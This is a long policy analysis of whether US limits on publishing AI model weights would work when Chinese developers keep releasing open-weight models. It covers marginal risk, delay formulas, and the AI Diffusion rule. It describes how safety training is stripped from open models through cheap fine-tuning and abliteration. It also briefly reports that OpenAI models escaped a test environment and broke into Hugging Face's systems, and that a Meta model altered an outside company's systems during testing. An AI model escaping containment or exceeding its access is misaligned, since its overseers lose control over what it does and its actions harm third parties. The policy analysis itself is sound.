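# Chinese open-weight AI models and the case for US limits on publishing weights

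## Open weights, US limits and the holdout problem

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has posted online for anyone to download and run. Most of the capable ones now come from China. The strongest American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed, which means customers pay to send them requests but don't get a copy. American policymakers have debated since at least 2023 whether to limit what American companies may publish, mostly out of fear that criminals or rival governments would misuse the models. But a US limit would bind only Americans, and if Chinese developers keep publishing models that are nearly as good, it isn't obvious that the limit would achieve anything.

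Five Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that released its R1 model in January 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that R1 set off a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that was the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud giant, makes the Qwen models. By March 2026 other developers had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes GLM. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, offers low-cost models under its own name.

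### Publishing weights and selling access

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model uses them in a very long series of arithmetic operations that turn its input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the model produces the right outputs. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments. The developer ends up with a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

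Publishing the weights file shares less than open-source software usually does. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The weights are what matter for the question of limits.

A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can see their requests, block some of them, change the model or switch it off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every user worldwide (Khawam 2026,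 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This was possible because the models ran under one company's control. Kimi K3's weights are public, so nobody could disable it in the same way.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reviewed open weights in 2024. The *Background* chapter of its review explains why publication is hard to undo. A site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts takedowns as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones.

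A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control of its safeguards. A closed model usually has at least two: training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out the filters. They can also cheaply remove the refusals, which are built into the weights. One way is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen examples. Another is "abliteration", or finding the part of the model that produces refusals and removing it.

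*Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for under $200, cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about one per cent. It also reports that abliteration has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

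These figures need qualifying because abliteration can damage a model's other abilities, and the largest models are too big to run on home computers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government body that tests AI models, calls such safeguards trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less for an attacker to unlock. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists tamper-resistant open models as a research goal.

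### Two reasons for a limit

People who favour a US limit have two aims, which debates often conflate. One is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help towards a weapon or an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would turn up. Two models that had already lost their safety training complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. When someone runs a model like that on private hardware, no company can read logs of what they do or close their account.

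The same pilot supports a limit less than those numbers suggest. As released, open models were not clearly less safe than closed ones: Falcon3, from a developer in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's closed Claude ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. Closed models can lose their safeguards too. The article mentions a commercial one that lost them after fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost a few dollars. But a company can notice and stop this when it happens on its own servers. The article concludes that developers should test open models more thoroughly before release, and it explicitly does not argue against publishing weights.

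The other aim is to keep an advantage over rival states, above all China. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the 2024 review, warns that a rival could build American weights into military and intelligence systems, for example for target recognition or drone swarms, without the American developer knowing. The rival could also get by with fewer advanced chips, which would undercut US controls on chip exports. Chinese labs had by then used the design of Meta's open Llama models to train their own. NTIA could not say, however, how much American weights had helped.

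A holdout, meaning a country or developer that keeps publishing weights that others withhold, affects the two aims differently. A criminal needs only one model good enough for the job, whoever made it. When an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, the hacking tool reportedly ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Once a comparable Chinese model is available for download, an American limit will have done little against misuse except delay it.

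Whether Chinese companies publish their weights hardly matters for rivalry with China, because Beijing can presumably use Chinese labs' models either way. It matters more how good those models are and how much American weights would improve them. A delay is also more useful against a military rival than against criminals. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by six months indefinitely. A US limit then postpones each new danger from criminals by six months, which gives defenders time to patch their systems and little else. Against a military rival, keeping a six-month lead is the purpose of the policy. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, a US limit would start to hinder criminals substantially, while its effect on Beijing would stay about the same. A hostile state with no strong labs of its own is closer to the criminals' position, since it depends on what others publish.

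### Limits on publishing and limits on use

"Restricting open weights" can mean limiting publication, which would stop Americans from releasing weights, or limiting use, which would stop or discourage Americans from running weights that Chinese companies have released. The holdout problem applies to publishing limits, but much of the 2026 debate in Washington has been about use.

The reasons for use limits are mostly different too. The House Homeland Security Committee fears that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models whose behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. It compares these models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Use limits could help with that, but they would not stop a criminal gang abroad from downloading and using the same model.

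*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites Axios reporting that officials were considering procurement restrictions, security warnings and the Entity List in July 2026. The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled items without a licence. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had listed no Chinese lab over distillation (training one model on another's outputs) by mid-October. Listing may not change much, since Americans still run models from Z.ai, which was already on the list for other reasons.

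One of those Americans was Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the company's systems. Leading closed models' safeguards blocked its attempt to analyse the attack, because the logs were full of real attack code. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) gives this as a reason not to ban foreign weights outright. It is a single case, but it shows that a use limit can take a tool away from defenders.

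The two kinds of limit also conflict. American companies choose Chinese weights partly because they lack an American alternative at the same price and performance. The first heading in the House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations is to build one. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A publishing limit strict enough to cover competitive American models would rule out the alternative these plans rely on.

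### The holdout objection

The starting point is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. NTIA adopted this standard in 2024 and counted only the risk a future release would add beyond that of weights already in circulation. By this standard, a release adds little risk if a comparable model is already available.

Suppose the United States forbids its developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability, and within months a Chinese developer publishes a model at about that level. Anyone who wanted the American model to do harm would download the Chinese one. So would the start-ups, universities and foreign governments that wanted it for ordinary purposes, and they would build their products around it. The danger would be about the same as without the limit, but American developers would have lost those users.

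Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, goes further and argues that an American ban would make the world less safe. Hedlin argues that American labs are best placed to invent safeguards that survive tampering, and that publishing models would spread those safeguards. Without American competition, more dangerous Chinese models would fill the gap. The US government would also look insincere if it proposed joint rules for open models but had no open models of its own. Much of this argument depends on safeguards that nobody has yet made work reliably, though the simpler claim that a ban would leave the danger in place and give away the market does not.

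But NTIA itself warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that each release may look acceptable beside the last while the total risk keeps growing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes keeping any model that fails a safety assessment off the US market, whether its developer is foreign or American. He answers the objection that bad actors would download the weights anyway by arguing that they need a site to host the file or a cloud company to run it, and that US law reaches Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He concedes that US law does not easily reach offshore facilities, and looks to cooperation with China to cover them. This is a large concession, because a determined criminal would use those facilities.

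The strength of the objection at any time depends on three facts. The first is how close the best foreign model is to the American one that a limit would hold back. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The House Homeland Security Committee says it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. Its main example is a Z.ai model that reportedly matched an American one, Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this example is better evidence that the lag is short than that it has disappeared.

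The effect of a US limit also depends on how likely the foreign developer is to publish its weights. If the aim is to stop criminals, a closed Chinese model undermines the limit much less than an open one, because its owner can still monitor users and refuse them access. Most Chinese labs do publish their weights, according to Luong, but they decide separately for each model. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it put the weights online.

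The last question is whether Chinese publishing will continue, which matters because a law can outlive many generations of models. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for the country to "encourage open source and openness". In the same speech he asked for security and controllability, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims. Uren suspects that the run of powerful free releases is coming to an end, because a government so attached to control will not long tolerate hacking tools whose safeguards are easily stripped. If Uren is right, the holdout objection to a US limit aimed at criminals could become much weaker, though not because of anything in American law.

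## When a foreign release cancels a domestic limit

A few months before NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out six steps for measuring it. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and what already defends against it. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models add to that harm, ask how easily defenders could respond, and list the assumptions behind the answer.

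A study that tests only an open model can make it look more dangerous than it is. The model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet, and the study doesn't measure how much the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own early assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same AI. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easy for non-experts to produce. The judgement about software flaws is now old, and the South Korean bank attacks of 2026 suggest that it needs redoing.

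### The choice of baseline

A foreign release changes the answer because the harm it makes possible counts as existing risk when an analyst assesses a similar American model.

OpenAI reasoned roughly this way before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The company found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models, and this finding contributed to its decision to publish. Some of those existing models were Chinese. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release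 Risk Management* (2026). A Chinese lab could now make the same comparison with gpt-oss in the baseline, and if developers in both countries reason this way, they can keep citing each other's latest release to justify their next one.

Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones, and the choice matters a great deal for a US limit. Under NTIA's standard, which counts only weights already in circulation, an American model that is clearly ahead of every foreign open model adds risk on the day it comes out. The holdout objection usually relies instead on a forecast of what foreign developers will publish in the coming months, which shows only that the added risk would be temporary.

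The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically make even the simpler comparison between a model and existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because people keep fine-tuning a model after they download it. Kapoor and colleagues say their own framework isn't a complete rule for deciding on a release, since it leaves out the benefits of publishing and any unforeseen dangers.

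### How long a limit keeps a capability unpublished

A short formula shows what the forecast implies. Suppose an American developer would publish a model with some dangerous capability today, but the law forbids it. A foreign developer will have an equivalent in L months, which is the capability lag, and will publish it with probability p. T is the number of months over which we are judging the limit. With probability p the capability stays unpublished for L months, and otherwise it stays unpublished for all T. The average is:

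pL + (1 − p)T

Over a 24-month horizon with a six-month lag, which is within UK AISI's estimate for cyber capability, the limit keeps the capability unpublished for six months if the foreign developer is certain to publish. The average rises to 9.6 months if the probability of publication is 0.8, and to 15 months if it is 0.5. The table adds a shorter and a longer lag.

| Chance that a holdout publishes | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
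|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 |

*Average months unpublished, over a 24-month horizon.*

The longer averages come mostly from cases where nobody publishes. With a six-month lag and even odds of a foreign release, the capability stays unpublished for either six or 24 months, which averages to 15. The average therefore depends on the horizon. With the same lag and odds, it is nine months for a 12-month horizon and 21 months for a 36-month horizon. When a foreign release is certain, the horizon doesn't affect the average, as long as the horizon is longer than the lag.

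With a lag of six months, cutting the chance of foreign publication by ten percentage points adds 1.8 months to the average delay, while lengthening the lag by one month adds at most one month. If the US government could influence either, it might therefore gain more delay by dissuading Chinese labs from publishing than by slowing their progress.

The formula assumes that Americans obey the limit, that nobody steals or leaks the weights, and that a foreign model is either equivalent or useless. It also assumes that a foreign developer either publishes as soon as it catches up or doesn't publish within the horizon, and that the US limit itself changes neither L nor p. The formula counts months but doesn't measure the value of each month.

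L runs from the day the American weights would have come out, whereas the usually quoted lags compare open models with the best closed ones. American companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, so the quoted lag is the right number only for a US developer that wants to publish at the frontier. A limit that had stopped gpt-oss in August 2025 would have delayed the release of open models with its level of biological knowledge by about zero months, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published comparable models.

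### Several holdouts

China has more than one developer, and a single release is enough to end the delay. If each of n developers independently publishes with probability q, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At q = 0.5, that chance is 50 per cent with one developer and 97 per cent with five. Even if each developer is reluctant, with q = 0.2, the chance with five is 67 per cent.

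*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to expect too many releases even from people who mean well. When several agents can each take a step alone, and each follows its own judgement of whether the step is good for everyone, the step happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent in effect decides for the rest. Özcan and colleagues describe how this can happen in AI, where one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any evaluation.

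This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the labs decide independently, but Chinese labs all answer to one government. Suppose that Beijing can stop all five, and does so with probability 0.4. The chance of at least one release is then 0.6 × 97 per cent, or 58 per cent, and no number of additional developers could raise it above 60 per cent. In the first formula, with the same lag and horizon, the average delay rises from 6.6 months to 13.5. The figure of 0.4 is only an example, but the number of developers matters much less if one authority can stop them all from publishing. A shared commercial motive would have a similar effect. If publishing stopped paying for one lab, it might well stop paying for the others, and five labs that always made the same choice would be no more likely to publish than one.

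Additional developers also affect the lag. Suppose the quickest holdout catches up in six months and a slower one in ten, and each publishes with probability 0.5. The average delay is 11.5 months, compared with 10.5 if both took six. A count of holdouts therefore overstates the problem if most of them are well behind the leader.

### Who has to wait

Different actors gain a capability at different times. A state agency may steal weights or train its own model long before an amateur can download one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. Each actor finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random wait that averages 1/λ years, where λ is the sum of the success rates of that actor's routes to a substitute. These routes include theft, distillation, access bought through a middleman and foreign releases. If the withheld model is equally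 useful to everyone, what publishing it adds for an actor by year t is proportional to e^(−λt), the chance that the actor would otherwise still be waiting.

Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the scattered defenders who maintain most software. After a year without publication, the attackers have a 61 per cent chance of holding a substitute and the defenders 50 per cent, so the limit has held back the defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the result reverses, and publication would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' chance of access as to the defenders'. Nobody has measured these rates, so the model is more useful for showing what to measure than for giving an answer.

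Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so a release gives them nearly all of it. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a 2025 Just Security article, likewise distinguishes states such as China from smaller or non-state groups.

A Chinese open release doesn't fully fit Commey's model, which assumes that actors find substitutes independently, because attackers, defenders and amateurs could all download it on the same day. A US limit holds back amateurs most effectively, and they are also the group that a foreign release helps most suddenly, though they might wait a little longer to use very large models, which need expensive hardware.

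If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, Commey argues, withholding leaves that state as capable as before and deprives defenders of a tool. Withholding is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough irreversible harm, to make up for that loss. Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model closed came out best in 25 per cent of the combinations where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes, and in 13 per cent where they were quickest. The exact percentages are unreliable, because the overall share for the closed policy rose from 8 to 32 per cent as the range of assumptions widened. The holdout objection does predict a lower share when substitutes arrive quickly, but the closed policy still came out best in some of those cases, mostly because opportunistic misuse was severe.

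### Whether a limit would feed the holdout

So far L and p have been facts about foreign developers that an American law doesn't affect. Many critics think the law would make both worse. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, a 2026 article from Just Security, argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would only steer users towards Chinese models. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says countries that want AI under their own control would also turn to Chinese models, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of ceding leadership in open models.

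Users would plausibly move to Chinese models, but it is less obvious that this would make the models better. People who download weights don't pay the developer for them, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models generally don't see the feedback and usage logs that closed developers learn from. Extra users might help a Chinese lab attract investors, paying customers for its hosted service, and outside developers who build tools around its models. These benefits would give the lab a reason to keep publishing, so I expect a larger effect on p than on L.

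The two effects differ in size. Suppose the lag is six months and the odds of publication are even. If the limit encourages Chinese labs to publish, raising the probability to 0.8, the average delay falls from 15 months to 9.6. If the limit instead shortens the lag to four months, the average delay falls only to 14.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) suggest that American attempts at denial, above all the chip controls, may have pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of AI technologies and then give it away. Their main evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of chip controls. But the gap could also have narrowed if the controls slowed China down while other factors sped it up, so this doesn't show whether the controls helped or hindered China. A limit on publishing weights would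 also differ from chip controls, because foreign customers would lose free American models but could still pay for access to closed ones.

A US limit could also lengthen the lag if Chinese labs study published American weights or train on their outputs, because it would remove some of that material. If the lag grew from six months to nine, with a 0.8 chance of publication, the average delay would rise from 9.6 months to 12. Lags measured while American weights were freely available would then understate the delay that a limit could achieve.

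How much this matters depends on which American models the Chinese labs learn from. The 2025 Just Security article says that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's o1, which was a closed model, so a limit on publishing weights would not have prevented this. To slow this kind of learning, the US would have to restrict access to closed models, which is a separate policy with its own drawbacks.

### Matching the dangerous skill

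A foreign model can match an American one on average scores but lack the ability that worried the regulator. Commey therefore defines a substitute separately for each task. A model might be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out a break-in by itself. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticize research that lumps different cyber threats together.

L and p in the formula should therefore describe the particular skill. If Chinese models trail by six months in general but by 12 in some part of weapons design, and the chance of publication is 0.8, a limit aimed at that part delays it by 14.4 months on average, rather than 9.6. The correction can also shorten the delay, since a foreign model with a lower average score might be just as good at the dangerous task. Model size also matters, because a Chinese model that needs a rack of servers is a poor replacement for an American one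 that runs on a laptop, at least for a criminal without access to servers.

### The "open-weight paradox"

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative shifts risk instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. Countries without the computing power to train their own models would suffer most.

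The evidence that a foreign release would cancel a domestic limit comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancelled the benefit, which would require knowing how much activity stopped and how much moved elsewhere. Public chatbots are also a weak comparison for open weights, because the companies that run them can still monitor their users. Displacement is easier with open weights in one respect, since downloading a Chinese model is cheaper than smuggling a chip and usually legal.

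Gomes would put safeguards into the chips instead, so that the hardware could provide proof of how it had been used and would restrict itself if its owner stopped reporting. Gomes accepts that older chips would run without such safeguards for years and that the plan needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers. A holdout country could also make chips without the safeguards and sell them to anyone who wanted to avoid the rules. The plan would largely fail to cover small models that run on ordinary computers.

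Another argument under the same name is that adapting a published model costs so much less than training one that controls on the people who train models don't reach the people who adapt them. This is a good argument against trying to recall weights that are already public, but a weaker one against limiting the next release, since cheap fine-tuning can't usually turn a weak model into a frontier one. Khawam takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

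### Restraint and agreement

A US limit that achieves little alone might still help bring about an agreement under which Chinese labs stop publishing weights too. In the example with five developers, the chance that Beijing stopped them all was 40 per cent. If American restraint raised it to 70 per cent, the chance of a release would fall from 58 per cent to 29 per cent, and the average delay would rise from 13.5 months to 18.8 months. Most plausible changes in the lag would bring a smaller gain.

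Not everyone agrees that restraint would have this effect. Hedlin expects the opposite, because two countries that both publish frontier models would give up comparable things. MacCarthy thinks that making safety checks a condition of access to the US market would give Washington leverage in talks with China, and points out that the two governments already cooperate against online scam centres. But such checks would limit the use of models, and they don't require the US to first forbid its own developers to publish.

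Graylin and Rosenwasser think the Americans who are waiting for China to move first have missed that it already requires public-facing AI services to undergo a security assessment before launch. However, Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI focus more on matters such as content control and intellectual property than on the dangers particular to advanced models. A Chinese lab could satisfy rules like those and still publish a model that an American limit would have held back.

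## What US legal texts say about published weights

US officials have twice examined in detail whether to control published weights, in a 2024 policy report and a 2025 export rule, and both times they decided not to. In 2024 they thought there was too little evidence of danger. In 2025 they also argued that controls on models behind the frontier would fail because foreign developers would supply equivalents.

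### The 2024 advice to monitor

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. In a fact sheet (2024), NTIA gave firmer advice, recommending that the government not restrict open weights "for currently available systems".

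NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it, possibly by restricting access to some models. It wanted the government to measure, among other things, the lag between leading closed models and open ones. It expected open models to match closed ones "within months or years", so a dangerous ability in a closed model would give early warning of the same ability in open ones. But it admitted that the government might get the evidence needed to justify a restriction only after a developer had released the model.

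In 2024 NTIA could still describe many American open models as more advanced than most closed models from other countries, which helps explain its worry about rivals building on them. It also considered an example in which another country banned open weights while the United States kept publishing them. The country with the ban would have to block its citizens from foreign sites that hosted the weights. If the US adopted a ban today, it would face the same problem, and limiting publication would do little at home unless it also limited use.

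The NTIA report was only advice, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first US export control on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion rule, mostly concerned chips, but it also added the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations to the list of controlled technologies as ECCN 4E091.

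The count covers the arithmetic in the original training run and any later fine-tuning. For a simple model, the rule's method gives 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data in tokens (word fragments). Meta's largest open model at the time had 405 billion weights and had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a bit over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

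A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and BIS would refuse applications by default. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, if they stored the weights securely. Customers anywhere could still use the models through an app or programming interface.

The entry didn't cover published weights, however powerful the model. An American developer with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send a private copy to a Brazilian bank, and probably wouldn't have got one, but it could have posted the same file online without a licence. This exclusion was deliberate, and the rule's security guidelines for data centres, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, end by stating that nothing in them prevents the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

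BIS gave two reasons for leaving open models out. First, it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. Second, it thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", since small companies and safety researchers depended on open weights. It promised to keep monitoring the issue. Neither reason would necessarily apply to an open model at the frontier, so the exclusion was a weaker commitment to openness than it appeared.

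The holdout objection appears in the rule, but BIS used it to explain why it was not controlling weaker models. BIS wrote that controls on models below the threshold "would be ineffective" because such models were already available from foreign sources. It expected foreign developers to keep releasing more powerful models, which would defeat controls on anything behind the frontier. The rule therefore depended on the most advanced closed models still being scarce enough to be worth controlling.

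The rule also covered some foreign models. If a Chinese developer trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US export rules, the weights also needed a US licence, at least formally. Both Chinese and American developers could avoid the licence requirement by publishing their weights. This gave them a small incentive to publish, though few companies would release a frontier model's weights just to avoid licensing.

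### How a Chinese release would have loosened the control

BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open one. It reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. The exemption did not distinguish between American and foreign releases, so a Chinese model could determine which American companies' closed models were exempt.

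BIS described the exemption differently in the rule's introduction and in the control entry. According to the introduction, the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would determine which closed models were "less powerful" than the best open one. The control entry set a threshold equal to the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best published one on an aggregate of common benchmarks. Any model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

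The control's threshold was in effect 10^26 training operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If a Chinese developer had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the entry would no longer have covered closed American models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. Their owners could have sent the weights abroad, even to China, unless another export rule applied. BIS added that the number needed to match the best open model should not fall as training methods improved, so later gains in efficiency would not have restored the control.

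ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, described this as a threshold that would "float upwards" with published models. That is right for a model that takes a lot of computation to match. But if the Chinese developer had trained an equally strong model with 3 × 10^25 operations and published its method, M would have been at most 3 × 10^25. That is below the original threshold, so the threshold would not have moved. A closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even if the free Chinese model outperformed it. Under the wording in the introduction, the same American model would have been exempt.

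The control entry would normally prevail over the introduction, so the most efficient Chinese releases might not have loosened the control. A developer that published its weights but kept its training method secret could have loosened it more, because others would have needed more operations to match the result. This is an odd outcome for a provision meant to reflect what was freely available, since how much computation went into training a model doesn't matter to the people who download it.

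Distillation complicated the count further. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the operations used to generate that data also counted. If the other model was closed, the operations used to train it counted too. On one reading, which BIS never had to confirm or reject, the total for a cheap Chinese model distilled from a closed American one would have included the American model's operations, which could have pushed that total above 10^26.

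The exemption also relied on average performance. An American closed model that scored below a Chinese open model overall would have been exempt even if it was better at, say, designing a pathogen, and therefore worth stealing.

A closed model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) An American company could therefore have fine-tuned a Chinese model heavily, within that limit, and exported the unpublished result without a licence under this entry.

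### Withdrawal and the AI Action Plan

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The Federal Register's record of the rule, filed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), links to a planned rulemaking called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct.

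The department said the rule would burden American companies and offend countries it placed in a second tier for chip purchases. These complaints had little to do with weights, so the withdrawal doesn't show that officials had changed their minds about controlling closed weights. It made no practical difference to open weights, which were already exempt.

Because the weights control was never enforced, there is no record of whether it would have prevented thefts, encouraged companies to publish or driven customers to Chinese models. The text is good evidence of what officials believed in January 2025. Officials with access to classified assessments had concluded that controls on ordinary models fail when foreign models are available. But they didn't estimate how long the most advanced models would stay scarce, and a publishing limit would depend on that estimate. DeepSeek released R1 a week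 after the rule took effect, and the American debate changed quickly.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved US policy from tolerating open weights to promoting them. It argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and that the US needed leading open models of its own. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It also proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities, and asked NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

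The plan dealt with Chinese models separately, calling for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, to examine them for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. It treated competition from open Chinese models as a reason for Americans to publish more. But the plan is a statement of policy, so the administration that issued it, or a later one, could drop it without changing any law.

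### The law in December 2026

No federal rule on the public record forbids Americans from publishing a model's weights on the grounds that the model is too capable. Other laws apply, such as those on classified information, but they don't depend on how capable a model is.

The government now reviews some models before release under a voluntary programme, but it has disclosed little about how the programme works. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the programme apparently excludes both American and Chinese open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese models. He also considers the programme "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or some other penalty.

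If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, a developer faces less scrutiny when it gives up control of a model than when it keeps control. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests that apply to 1.1. The holdout objection supports this exemption less than it supports publishing itself, because a review might delay an American release by a few weeks but need not stop it, and the government would learn something about what the model can do.

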